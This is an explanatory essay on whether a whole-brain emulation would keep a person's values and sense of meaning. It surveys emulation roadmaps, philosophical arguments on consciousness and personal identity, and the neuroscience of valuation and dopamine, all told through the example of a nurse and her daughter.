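# Could whole-brain emulation carry over a person's values and what gives their life meaning, and how far does that depend on technology?

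## What would count as carrying a person's values over?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind into a computer, by emulation or another copying method. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that doing so is probably still a few decades away. Someone who hopes to live on in this way presumably wants the copy to love the people they love and keep caring about the things they care about, not just talk as they do. Whether it could depends partly on facts about brains and computers, and partly on what should count as carrying over a person's values.

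### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator makes one machine behave like another by reproducing its low-level functions. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's behavior, while an emulation matches the internal causes of that behavior at some chosen level of detail.

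Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal definition. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t. One rule, f, takes that state and the inputs I to the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another rule, g, turns the state into visible output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f apart from a relabelling of the states. Without that condition, a contrived G could make every output correct even if nothing inside the model resembled the original. No brain model could meet the definition exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny initial differences then grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore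 require only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would either find the trace of the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. For values, this difference matters most in situations the person never met, where a record of past choices offers little guidance.

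Zanichelli and colleagues caution that an emulation is a kind of model, and that how faithful it is to the original is a separate matter of degree. A model could therefore qualify as an emulation and still reproduce a person's values inaccurately.

### Scanning, modelling and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide whole-brain emulation into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running that very large model. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians chemically fix the tissue after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software and human proofreaders then trace the neurons from one section to the next.

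The main product of this tracing is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) proposed the word in *The Human Connectome*. They described a square table with a row and a column for every element of the brain, which could be a single neuron, a small group of neurons or a whole region. The table has a 1 where one element connects to another and a 0 where it does not, with further entries for each connection's strength, its delay and whether it excites or inhibits. They preferred regions for a first human draft because a brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections, which made a neuron-by-neuron map infeasible, and because individual synapses change quickly. Emulation needs the finer detail they set aside, so its map would record connections that were still changing at the time of the scan.

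Wiring alone does not determine how a brain behaves, so Zanichelli and colleagues add to the scheme recordings of living brains, which show how strongly and how often connected neurons fire. They also want researchers to test a finished model by giving it a real or simulated body and comparing its behaviour with the original's.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, as long as they had the low-level facts and the local rules by which each part changes state. If they are right, a person's values would be copied along with everything else, and nobody would have to find them in the tissue or even know what they were. But nobody could look the values up to confirm the result, so people would have to watch what the emulation did and ask it what it cared about.

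### The early history of the idea

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people gradually replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts, without any break in consciousness. The first popular account with technical detail was *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) asks the reader to imagine being a patient on an operating table, fully awake. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that models that layer, and adjusts it until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly. The patient can then press a button that lets the program stand in for the tissue, and does so until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon removes the cells only after this test, then repeats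 the process layer by layer until the skull is empty.

Moravec's predictions about what would happen afterwards get less attention. He expected that the patient, now able to think a thousand times faster, would first edit the program to delay boredom and then enlarge its memory. Later, people would merge their memories with those of others, until most of what anyone remembered had happened to somebody else. So in the best-known early scenario, the copy is exact on the first day, but the patient soon chooses to become a very different sort of person.

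The engineering literature has a good deal on how one might copy a brain, but rather little on whether the person's concerns would come with it. In a 1989 technical report that Sandberg and Bostrom call the first careful analysis, Ralph Merkle predicted that a complete map of the cellular connections in something as large as a human brain was a few decades off. Robin Hanson looked at the economics in 1994 and concluded that copyable workers would bring dramatic economic and demographic change. The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, whose organisers deliberately left out identity and ethics until the neuroscience was clearer. Zanichelli and colleagues also left out consciousness and the preservation of personality when they returned to the subject in 2025.

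### What the roadmap counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom did, however, set out a ladder of achievements, and its upper rungs touch on the question.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional, high-resolution scan of a whole brain |
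| 2 | Brain database | A database that joins the scan to the parts list |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
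| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, at the limit so well that acquaintances cannot tell the difference |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person, whose future that person has reason to care about as their own |

The three entries at level 6 are separate achievements. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how they relate to one another or whether reaching levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them. They limit their analysis to levels 1 to 5.

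An emulation of a nurse who has a daughter and a religious faith might answer a hospital's night-time advice line so well that her colleagues noticed no change. It would then fill her role, but whether it felt anything would remain an open question. Or it might have experiences just like hers while she was still alive and working on the ward. It would then be a mind like hers, but it would be hard to call it her continuation, since she would be carrying on without it. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that even an atom-for-atom copy, which should meet every other criterion, might not be a continuation of the original person. An emulation could also, in principle, continue the nurse's life while being unable to do her job, just as a stroke survivor who can never work again is still the same person.

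No level specifically tests whether values carry over. Level 5 comes closest, but it only requires the emulation to be more like the original brain than like any other. An emulation that lost the nurse's faith but kept nearly everything else would pass, because it would still resemble her brain more than anyone else's, though she might well consider it a failure.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy write in *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) that an emulation would begin with the original person's memories, personality traits and "internal value system". But they assume that the emulation would be indistinguishable from the original brain, and it follows almost automatically that it would have the same values. It is more useful to ask whether that assumption is right, and how much a copy could differ from the original before its values changed.

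### Four things called "values"

Feygin and colleagues take their definition of values from the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi: goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide a person's life. The scheme sorts values into ten kinds, including benevolence, tradition, security, achievement and stimulation. The nurse would probably rank benevolence and tradition high. Such rankings are useful for comparing people or cultures, but they are too coarse for judging a copy, since two nurses with the same ranking can love different daughters. The definition also covers only part of what people mean by "values", a word with at least four uses that matter here.

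A scan of preserved tissue might lose a momentary want, such as the nurse's desire for coffee and a chair at four in the morning. The loss would hardly matter, because the want would have passed within the hour.

Her stable dispositions to choose are the patterns her friends could describe. For example, she sits with a dying patient when she could be catching up on paperwork, and always answers when her daughter calls. She would rather not have some of these patterns, such as her habit of snapping at junior staff.

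Convictions held on reflection are the beliefs she would stand by after thinking them over, such as that patients deserve the truth, that God exists, and that she ought to forgive her brother. These can conflict with her dispositions. For example, she has believed for ten years that she should forgive her brother but has not done so.

The brain systems that produce new wants are different in kind, because they contain no particular goal that one could list. They are the processes of reward, emotion and learning that led her to love a daughter who had not existed before, and that might one day lead her to love a grandchild.

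A copy could have some of these without the others. A frozen emulation would reproduce the brain's moment-to-moment activity, but its connections could not change because it would lack the update rules, the processes by which neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes, hours and days. Such a copy of the nurse might express every conviction she held on the day of the scan, yet it could never form a lasting attachment to a grandchild born the following year. A species-generic emulation, level 4 in the roadmap, would have the normal human capacity to come to care about things, but it would not carry over anything she in particular cares about. For most purposes, then, carrying over her values means carrying over her dispositions, her convictions and the systems that produce new wants, and need not include her wants of the moment.

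The roadmap's softer standard for brain activity can be extended to values, so that the emulation's choices should fall within the range of her own variation. It doesn't have to make every choice she would have made, because she doesn't choose the same way on every shift herself. An emulation that refused a shift swap she might have accepted would not have lost her values. It would have lost them if it felt nothing when her daughter fell ill.

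### Two things called "meaning"

"Meaning" has a similar ambiguity. A person's sense of meaning is a fact about their psychology: whether their life seems to them to hang together and to be worth the trouble. Whether the life is in fact meaningful is a question about the life, and the answer may turn on what the person does, whom it helps and whether their beliefs about it are true. (Some philosophers would tie the second closely to the first, but one has to separate the two before one can argue about that.)

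The nurse could go through a bleak winter in which her work seems pointless even though she is keeping people alive. An emulation of her could have the opposite problem. It might work in a simulated hospital and believe that its patients are people when they are not. Its sense of meaning might be as strong as hers ever was, but most people would still say that something had gone badly wrong, and a better scan of her brain would not fix it.

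### Same at the start, the same later, and still making sense

Whether a person's values carry over involves three questions: whether the emulation has the same values when it first runs, whether it keeps them, and whether they still make sense in its new situation.

The emulation's starting values depend on how the brain stores values and how exact the copy is, so better scanners and models would help most here. If the copy is good enough, the emulation of the nurse wakes up loving her daughter, believing in God and wanting to look after the sick.

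It is harder to judge whether an emulation keeps those values over time, because the nurse's own values would have changed too. The worry is value drift, meaning changes that she did not choose or would not have endorsed. Her faith may be more vulnerable to drift than her love for her daughter, because she has sustained her faith for years by going to church with people she knows and by living with the prospect of death. An emulation with no congregation and no expected date of death might find after ten years that it had stopped praying without ever deciding to, though it might still ring her daughter every evening.

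Even a value that is copied intact and never drifts may not fit the emulation's circumstances. If the nurse is still alive, her daughter already has a mother at home, and it is unclear what rights or duties the emulation's devotion gives it. Philosophers call her love an indexical value because it refers to the person who holds it. She cares about *my* daughter, and the emulation may have no daughter in that sense. She also hopes for a resurrection, and her church may have no settled view on whether a computer model of her could share in it. Her wish to care for the sick would carry over better, because the emulation could still advise patients, although without a body it could not sit by a bed and hold someone's hand.

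## Why would a working copy of a brain have its owner's values?

People who expect an emulation to share its owner's values usually start from functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for a functionalist, is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends in turn to cause wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. The nurse's love for her daughter is the state that makes her pick up when the daughter rings, worry when she is late home, and turn down a better job in another town. Applied to emulation, the reasoning runs:

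1. A person's values are states of their brain, and each is the value it is because of what it does: what sets it off, how it combines with the person's other states, and what it leads them to choose.
2. An accurate emulation has states that do the same things.
3. So the emulation has the same values.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Philosophers who think that feeling or understanding requires more than the right organisation reject premise 1. Anyone who doubts that a computer could do everything living neurons do rejects premise 2. Someone could also accept the whole argument but object that the emulation would be a different person, whose values merely resembled the owner's.

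Premise 1 is hard to deny for some of the things we call "values". A disposition to answer when one's daughter calls is just a matter of what happens when she calls, so a system that reliably answers has it. The premise is far more open to dispute for the feeling that accompanies answering. Premise 2 is close to a definition, since a model whose states did different things from the brain's would be a poor emulation. It is still unclear whether anyone can build a good one and how exact it would have to be.

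The argument requires fewer assumptions than the usual case for living on inside a computer. *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (Gäb, 2023) identifies two assumptions behind that case. The first is that a person is their mind, so a body is optional. The second is that a mind is a pattern of information processing, which different media can carry just as ink, speech and Morse code can carry the same sentence. Someone could reject the first assumption and believe that the nurse dies when her body does, but still expect the emulation to love her daughter.

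### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The best-known defence of the idea that organisation is enough is a thought experiment about gradual replacement. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a computer model with one element for each neuron and for any other part of the brain that matters. Each element responds to every input exactly as the original part would. He calls this a functional isomorph of the brain. Chalmers acknowledges that it would be impossible to build if neurons do something no computer can calculate, but he assumes it is possible in order to ask whether it would be conscious.

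Suppose tiny devices replace the nurse's neurons one at a time, much as Moravec's robot surgeon replaced a brain layer by layer. Each device passes on the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so her behaviour never changes. She keeps saying that she is conscious and that she loves her daughter, even once none of her biological brain is left. Her experience must have disappeared suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.

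If her experience disappeared suddenly, a single replacement took her from full experience to none. Chalmers proposes dividing that component into ten or more smaller ones and replacing those in turn. Either the loss now spreads over several steps, which makes it a case of fading, or it happens at one of the smaller steps, and we can divide that component again. If the loss stayed sudden after every division, a person's entire conscious life would eventually have to depend on one neuron, or on part of one, which he thinks is extremely unlikely.

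If her experience faded, at some stage much of it had gone. Perhaps she saw only in black and white, yet still described the red of a blanket as readily as ever and believed what she said. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could function normally while being so wrong about her own experience, which leaves the possibility that her experience stays. If experience depends on organisation, an emulation with the same organisation should be conscious too, even if engineers assembled it all at once from a scan. Chalmers uses a further argument to conclude that it would have the same experiences as the original.

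The argument also applies to love, though I think less convincingly than to colour. If the nurse's feeling of love for her daughter faded during the procedure, at some stage she would feel half of what she used to and sincerely report no change. People do sometimes discover that they stopped loving someone long before they noticed. Usually their behaviour revealed it first, which by assumption could not happen here. So the mistake that the argument treats as absurd is less absurd for love, the case that matters most for values.

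Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives who behave normally with partly replaced brains, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right, but that belief wouldn't show that they are conscious, because they would behave the same way even if their experience had gone.

Some writers attack the thought experiment more directly by questioning its set-up. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) doubts that computation is enough to make an artificial system conscious. Among the objections he collects is one from the philosopher Ned Block, who says that the thought experiment assumes its conclusion. If consciousness does depend on biological material, replacing that material would change the person's consciousness, and they might not notice, because experience can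 change without the person being aware of the change.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, also philosophers, argue instead that the replacement parts could never match the originals. Neurons affect one another through electric fields, fine differences in timing and the chemistry that keeps them alive. Cao's example is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would need to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth adds that some neurons appear to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals building up, so even their firing is not purely a signal. If the parts differ, behaviour will eventually differ too, and we then need not conclude that experience stayed the same.

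This second objection is really an objection to premise 2, and it makes much of the dispute a question about how brains work. Neuroscientists could find that nitric oxide can be modelled coarsely with little effect on behaviour, or that it can't. Block's objection differs because no finding about behaviour would answer it.

### Whether computation is enough for consciousness

Doubts like Block's go back at least to the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the symbols in the book and passes back suitable answers. He seems to them to know Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols, which is all a computer does, is not enough to understand what the symbols mean.

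The standard reply is that the man is only a component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle also considered a version closer to emulation, in which the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes would reproduce the pattern of firing but not whatever it is about real neurons that causes a mind. Many readers share that intuition, but someone who had never met a conscious animal might also doubt that a brain, a kilogram and a half of wet cells, could understand anything.

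Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories*, says that Searle was essentially right that meaning does not come out of symbol manipulation. He cites the failure since 1980 to build machines that understand, and the trouble that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, had with questions about human culture. That evidence is weaker now, because language models answer most such questions easily. But his argument does not depend on it. He also says that a machine that passed for human in conversation would only have shown it could imitate human behaviour, and he could say the same of language models.

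In *Mind uploading*, Pigliucci (2014) replies to Chalmers. According to a critical review of the chapter published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he warns against confusing a simulation with the thing simulated, since a computer model of photosynthesis makes no sugar. He adds that only experiments can tell whether silicon neurons would work as well as carbon ones. The reviewer agrees that nobody knows which features of the brain a copy would need, and contrasts this with the artificial heart, where everything that matters about the organ's work is visible from outside. This is a good reason for uncertainty but a poor reason to say that a conscious emulation is impossible, because something can be possible even if nobody knows how to build it.

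Seth holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism, a name he takes from Searle, who used it for the somewhat different view that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's biology. Seth argues against the belief that the right computation would be enough for consciousness, whatever machine ran it. He does not claim to have shown that a conscious artefact is impossible, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based.

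Seth bases part of his case on energy use. Ordinary software can move from one machine to another because engineers keep hardware and program strictly apart, which requires constant error correction and therefore power. Brains run on very little power, so Seth infers that they are probably not computing in this portable way. If they compute at all, it would be what some researchers call "mortal computation", which depends on one particular piece of hardware and cannot outlast it. This seems a fair point about how brains work, but it doesn't rule out a computer reproducing what a brain does by using far more power. Seth accepts that a digital machine could approximate such processes, but replies that its computations would be different and that the match would not be guaranteed to be exact.

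Seth's other main argument is that simulating something doesn't always bring it about. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, because rain is made partly of water, but a simulated computation is still a computation. Chalmers uses almost the same examples, and both agree that the question is whether consciousness is more like rain or computation. Chalmers thinks it is more like computation, because nobody can explain how either silicon or neurons could give rise to experience, and he knows of no difference in principle between them. Seth thinks the difference may be that neurons are alive. A living cell continually rebuilds itself, and he links emotion to the brain's effort to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. The claim that valuing also requires a living organism needs separate evidence.

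Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If a machine could have them too, Seth has described what an emulation would need in order to feel, but hasn't shown that it would feel nothing. Asking the emulation wouldn't tell us whether it was conscious, since an accurate copy of the nurse would say it was either way.

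### What would carry over without feeling

Suppose the biological naturalists are right, and an emulation could do everything the nurse does without feeling anything. Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is broadly about what a system does, from consciousness, and says that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence. A chess program, for example, does in a sense play chess. By the same reasoning, the nurse's dispositions to choose would carry over. The emulation would take the daughter's calls, argue for more staff on the night shift and keep putting off the letter to her brother. If it had the brain's update rules, it could also acquire new dispositions, and might rearrange its week around a grandchild.

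However, Seth allows that some forms of biological intelligence might be impossible to simulate, for the same reasons that worry Cao. In that case, even the nurse's choices would sometimes come out wrong, and it would be hard to know in advance which ones.

Her convictions are a harder case, because Searle's and Seth's objections have different implications for them. If Searle's objection about meaning is right, the sentence "patients deserve the truth" would mean nothing to the emulation, so it would have no convictions, even though it would still tell its patients the truth. Seth's objection is about experience. A person can believe something for years without feeling anything about it most of the time, so his view seems to leave room for an emulation that has beliefs and reasons from them but feels nothing.

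On either view, the emulation would lack the feeling of caring. If the daughter fell ill, it would ring the hospital every hour and question the doctors as closely as the nurse would have done, but it would feel no dread when it called and no relief when the test came back clear. Whether it would have the nurse's values depends on which of them one hoped to preserve. It would keep most of what matters to the patients and the hospital. The daughter might never be able to tell the difference, but she would probably mind very much if she learned of it. If the nurse wanted someone to go on loving her daughter, the emulation would closely imitate that love without feeling it.

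The objection about consciousness puts Premise 1 in real doubt only for the part of valuing that consists in feeling. The premise still holds for the part that consists in choosing. Nobody can currently say which side is right about feeling.

### Whether the emulation would be the same person

Even an emulation that felt everything might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact, so that afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is only a copy when the original survives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn him into Dave. Pigliucci concludes that destructive uploading is suicide.

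Chalmers is slower to accept this, because gradual replacement gives a strong argument against it. If silicon circuits replaced one per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, no single step would seem to turn him into a different person, and if he survives every step he survives the whole series. The same process could take hours, minutes or seconds, until at the limit the whole brain is replaced at once, and it isn't obvious at what speed Dave would start to die. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive instant replacement, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident only about gradual replacement. Present scanning methods need dead, sliced tissue, so engineers are working on the route to emulation that he is less sure of.

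One response is that a person survives as whichever later being is the closest continuation of them. DigiDave would then be Dave if BioDave were dead, but not otherwise. Chalmers notes that this makes someone's survival depend on facts about somebody else, which many people find hard to believe.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, offered another way out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considered a person whose two brain hemispheres are transplanted into different bodies, each of which wakes up with the person's memories and character. The original can't be identical to both, because they are two people. Yet if only one transplant had worked, we would say that the person had survived, and it seems odd that a second success should amount to death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, which he called relation R, is what matters in survival, rather than identity. A person can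 have this relation to more than one successor, and it includes character, intentions and beliefs as well as memory. On Parfit's view, carrying over a person's values would preserve a large part of what matters in survival.

Gäb agrees with Parfit that personal identity is not what matters, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He cares whether any future experiences will be *his*, meaning present to him from the inside. He imagines a cable that makes another person's brain mirror his own, so that both see the same flower and feel the same about it. Each would still have a separate experience. Two people can therefore match in every thought and feeling without being one subject, so however many of his values were preserved, Gäb could not be sure that he would be there to have them. Because nobody has a theory of what makes an experience one's own, he regards uploading as a gamble, but thinks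 a dying person may as well take it.

Goldwater (2021) makes a more technical objection in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, comparing uploading to sending a fax. One machine scans a sheet of paper and sends instructions to another, which prints a new sheet, so only the information travels. He argues that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, like the text of a novel, and not a particular thing, like a painting. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if there are other copies, but a painting is lost when it burns. If minds were like novels, any number of copies could have the very same mind, with an equal claim to it. The main theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, all treat a person as a particular thing, so on his account none of them can allow for uploading.

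Goldwater also thinks that "gradual uploading" is a misleading name. Replacing the fibres of a sheet of paper one by one might make the sheet last for ever, but it would not fax the sheet to anyone. Similarly, a nurse whose neurons were replaced with silicon circuits would be a cyborg, and she would not have moved to a computer. Her survival would not show whether data sent to a computer across the room could be her. So even if gradual replacement preserves identity, it doesn't follow that instant copying does. The argument about consciousness is unaffected, because it depends on what kind of system the emulation is, not on how it came to exist. Goldwater grants for the sake of argument that organisation is enough for consciousness, and he takes no position on whether minds are abstract.

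His distinction is useful for thinking about values because many of them are plainly like the novel. Any number of nurses can hold the conviction that patients deserve the truth, without any one of them having the original. Most of a mind's values could therefore be sent even if the mind itself couldn't be. Goldwater mentions in a footnote that someone might want a copy that was not them to look after the people they love.

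In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026), published in a Chinese philosophy-of-science journal, Wang Huaping combines the worries about consciousness and identity into a single dilemma. He argues that consciousness is probably a "mortal computation". It needs a constant flow of energy, and the brain's energy use falls sharply under deep anaesthesia and in coma. Its settings come from one body's history and work only in that body, and it deteriorates as the body does. An emulation on an ordinary computer has none of these features, so in his view it would not be conscious and there would be no point in its continuing. A machine that did have them would be conscious, but its consciousness would belong to its own material and history, so it would never be the person who was copied.

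Wang also has a reply to gradual replacement. Chalmers says that if swapping neurons kills people, the ordinary turnover of cells and molecules should be killing them already. Wang answers that a living brain makes those changes itself as part of keeping itself going, whereas an engineer who swaps neurons for chips is dismantling that self-sustaining system from outside. He accepts that a perfect substitute for a neuron is possible in some abstract sense, but thinks the laws of nature rule it out.

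The first half of the dilemma depends on the case for mortal computation, and much of Wang's case consists of analogies. Consciousness fades in coma and ends in death, but it doesn't follow that everything conscious must be able to decay. The second half is more persuasive about survival but has little bearing on values. If a conscious machine woke up loving the nurse's daughter, the machine, Wang's "it", would be the one who loved her, but its love might be just as real.

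More philosophers expect a person to survive a teleporter than a brain emulation. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, whose results Chalmers reports, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, while 31 per cent chose death. Those who thought identity is psychological favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, and those who thought it is biological favoured death by 70 to 12. In the 2020 survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers published as *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), about 54 per cent chose death and about 27 per cent chose survival when asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Survival may have had less support there because emulation raises doubts about consciousness as well as identity. A philosopher who chose death could still consistently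 expect the emulation to keep all of the person's values, because the question was only about survival.

### What families take to be the same person

Relatives of people with dementia face a real version of the question, and Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked some of them about it in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They recruited 248 people with a family member who had one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour early on, so a considerate person may become callous or start to steal. Alzheimer's disease typically begins with memory loss. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys control of movement, which made those patients a useful comparison. The participants rated how their relative's abilities and character had changed, and how far the patient still seemed to be the same person.

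Families of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity. Across the diseases, change in moral traits was the strongest predictor of whether a patient seemed like someone else, while memory loss had no measurable effect after accounting for the other changes. This perceived change in identity also explained why relationships had got worse.

The study measured what relatives said they perceived at one point in time. A husband who says his wife is not the woman he married doesn't mean that she has died and a stranger has replaced her, so the study can't show whether Chalmers or Goldwater is right. It does suggest how people would receive an emulation. The nurse's daughter might well see her mother in an emulation that forgot a good deal but stayed as kind and honest as the nurse, and might not if it remembered every birthday but had turned cold. The study also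 gives some reason to test an emulation's moral character at least as carefully as its memory, which is easier to check.

### Two mothers and one daughter

Suppose the scan does the nurse no harm, and the emulation is conscious and has all her values. There are now two of them, one in the kitchen and one in a computer with a camera and a telephone line. Each would sincerely say that she cares most about "my daughter", who is sixteen.

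The nurse and her emulation agree on a good deal. Both want the daughter to be happy, to pass her exams and to stop seeing a boy they dislike. But the nurse also wanted to bring her daughter up herself and to be the person she came to when something went wrong. We can write this value as a rule with a variable: *x's daughter does well, and x is the one she turns to.* The copying reproduced the rule perfectly, but x is the nurse when the nurse holds it and the emulation when the emulation holds it. If the daughter has a bad evening and makes a single phone call, only one of them can get what she wants.

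Some of the nurse's other values don't refer to the person who holds them. Two people who both believe that "the sick should have someone to look after them" are working for the same thing. But the wish to go on living is a wish for one's own survival, so the nurse and her emulation can want different things. If the emulation's computer costs as much each year as a place at university, the nurse may think that the money should go to their daughter. The emulation loves the daughter just as much and may even agree, but only the emulation is being asked to give up its life.

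The copying lost nothing, so the nurse and her copy would give the same answers to a questionnaire on values. They are in conflict because their values match. A better scanner would not help, since a more exact copy would want the nurse's place in her daughter's life just as much as the nurse does.

Chalmers observes that people would naturally give BioDave the right to Dave's friends and possessions, on the ground that he is Dave. By that reasoning, the nurse keeps her daughter and her house, and the emulation wakes up having lost both. Parfit's view is more favorable to the emulation, since it would stand in the relation that matters just as the nurse does, but Chalmers points out that this leaves uncomfortable questions about who has which rights. The nurse could try to settle the matter beforehand by promising that if she wakes up in the computer, she will step back and be something like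 an aunt. The emulation would remember making the promise, and as a copy of someone who keeps her word, it would probably keep it. But the daughter made no such promise, and she might decide that both are her mothers, or that the emulation is only a machine, even though it misses her.

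## What in the brain holds values, and how exact must a copy be?

The nurse and her emulation would compete for the daughter only if the copying had worked. That would depend on how brains store and produce values. Neuroscientists understand some parts of this much better than others. Nobody has found a single place where the brain stores values. Areas at the front of the brain hold learned estimates of how good things are. The chemical dopamine helps revise those estimates, and older, deeper structures generate drives such as hunger, which make some things rewarding in the first place.

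### Learned values

The best-studied estimates of value are in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a paper on rival theories of the orbitofrontal cortex, describes neurons there that respond to the value of whatever is on offer. Some respond to a smell that an animal has learned to associate with a particular juice. They respond less once the animal has drunk as much of that juice as it wants, although the smell hasn't changed. Their activity must therefore depend partly on what the juice is worth to the animal at that moment.

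Human brains have similar signals. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains bid for snacks in an auction. Activity at many sites, including some in the orbitofrontal cortex, rose with the value a patient put on a snack. At other orbitofrontal sites, the signal also depended on how much the patient had valued the previous snacks, so a scan of those sites would not find one fixed number for each snack.

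*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews decades of research linking ventromedial damage to dramatic changes in personality and to poor economic and social decisions. It describes a common view that this region puts very different options on a single scale, which would let someone weigh a pay rise against an evening with a friend. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews evidence that the same regions respond to money, food, attractive faces and natural scenery, but challenges the idea that the brain has such a scale.

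The orbitofrontal cortex doesn't work alone. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, stimulating it can bias an animal's choices, but experiments that damaged or silenced it gave conflicting results. Value signals also appear in the medial prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and the striatum (a deeper structure involved in reward and habit). An engineer who copied the nurse's orbitofrontal cortex perfectly but guessed at the rest would probably lose some of what she cares about.

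### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how large groups of neurons respond and learn. The leading theory of what it does starts from the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. If V is the animal's current estimate of how good something is and r is the reward that arrives, then

error = r − V

new V = V + α × error

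The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error that is added to the old estimate to get the new one. A result better than the estimate raises it, a worse result lowers it, and a result that matches it leaves it unchanged.

Recordings from rats in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* fit this pattern. As a group, 44 dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived and less when an expected one didn't, and both effects shrank as the rats learned what to expect. Individually, however, only 13 of the 44 showed a significant change in firing for unexpected rewards, and only 7 for missing ones.

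Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the theory that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, but acknowledge that it is controversial. One reason is that dopamine doesn't only track reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues when no reward was involved. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine signal for errors in predicting actions as a "value-free teaching signal".

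Even where dopamine does track reward, it may not follow the textbook rule. In the model that *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* fits to one part of the striatum, the signal is the difference between the reward and a prediction based only on the stimulus in front of the animal, ignoring its other information. An emulation that applied the textbook rule everywhere might therefore learn the wrong things from its experiences, even if every connection was correct at the start.

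### Drives

The rule also needs a value for r, and the equation doesn't explain why juice or a child's laugh is rewarding. Part of the answer lies in the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and in the brainstem below it. Their circuits regulate hunger, thirst, temperature and sleep, and in mammals some also contribute to parental care. Hormones and other signals from the body act on these circuits and change what the animal finds rewarding.

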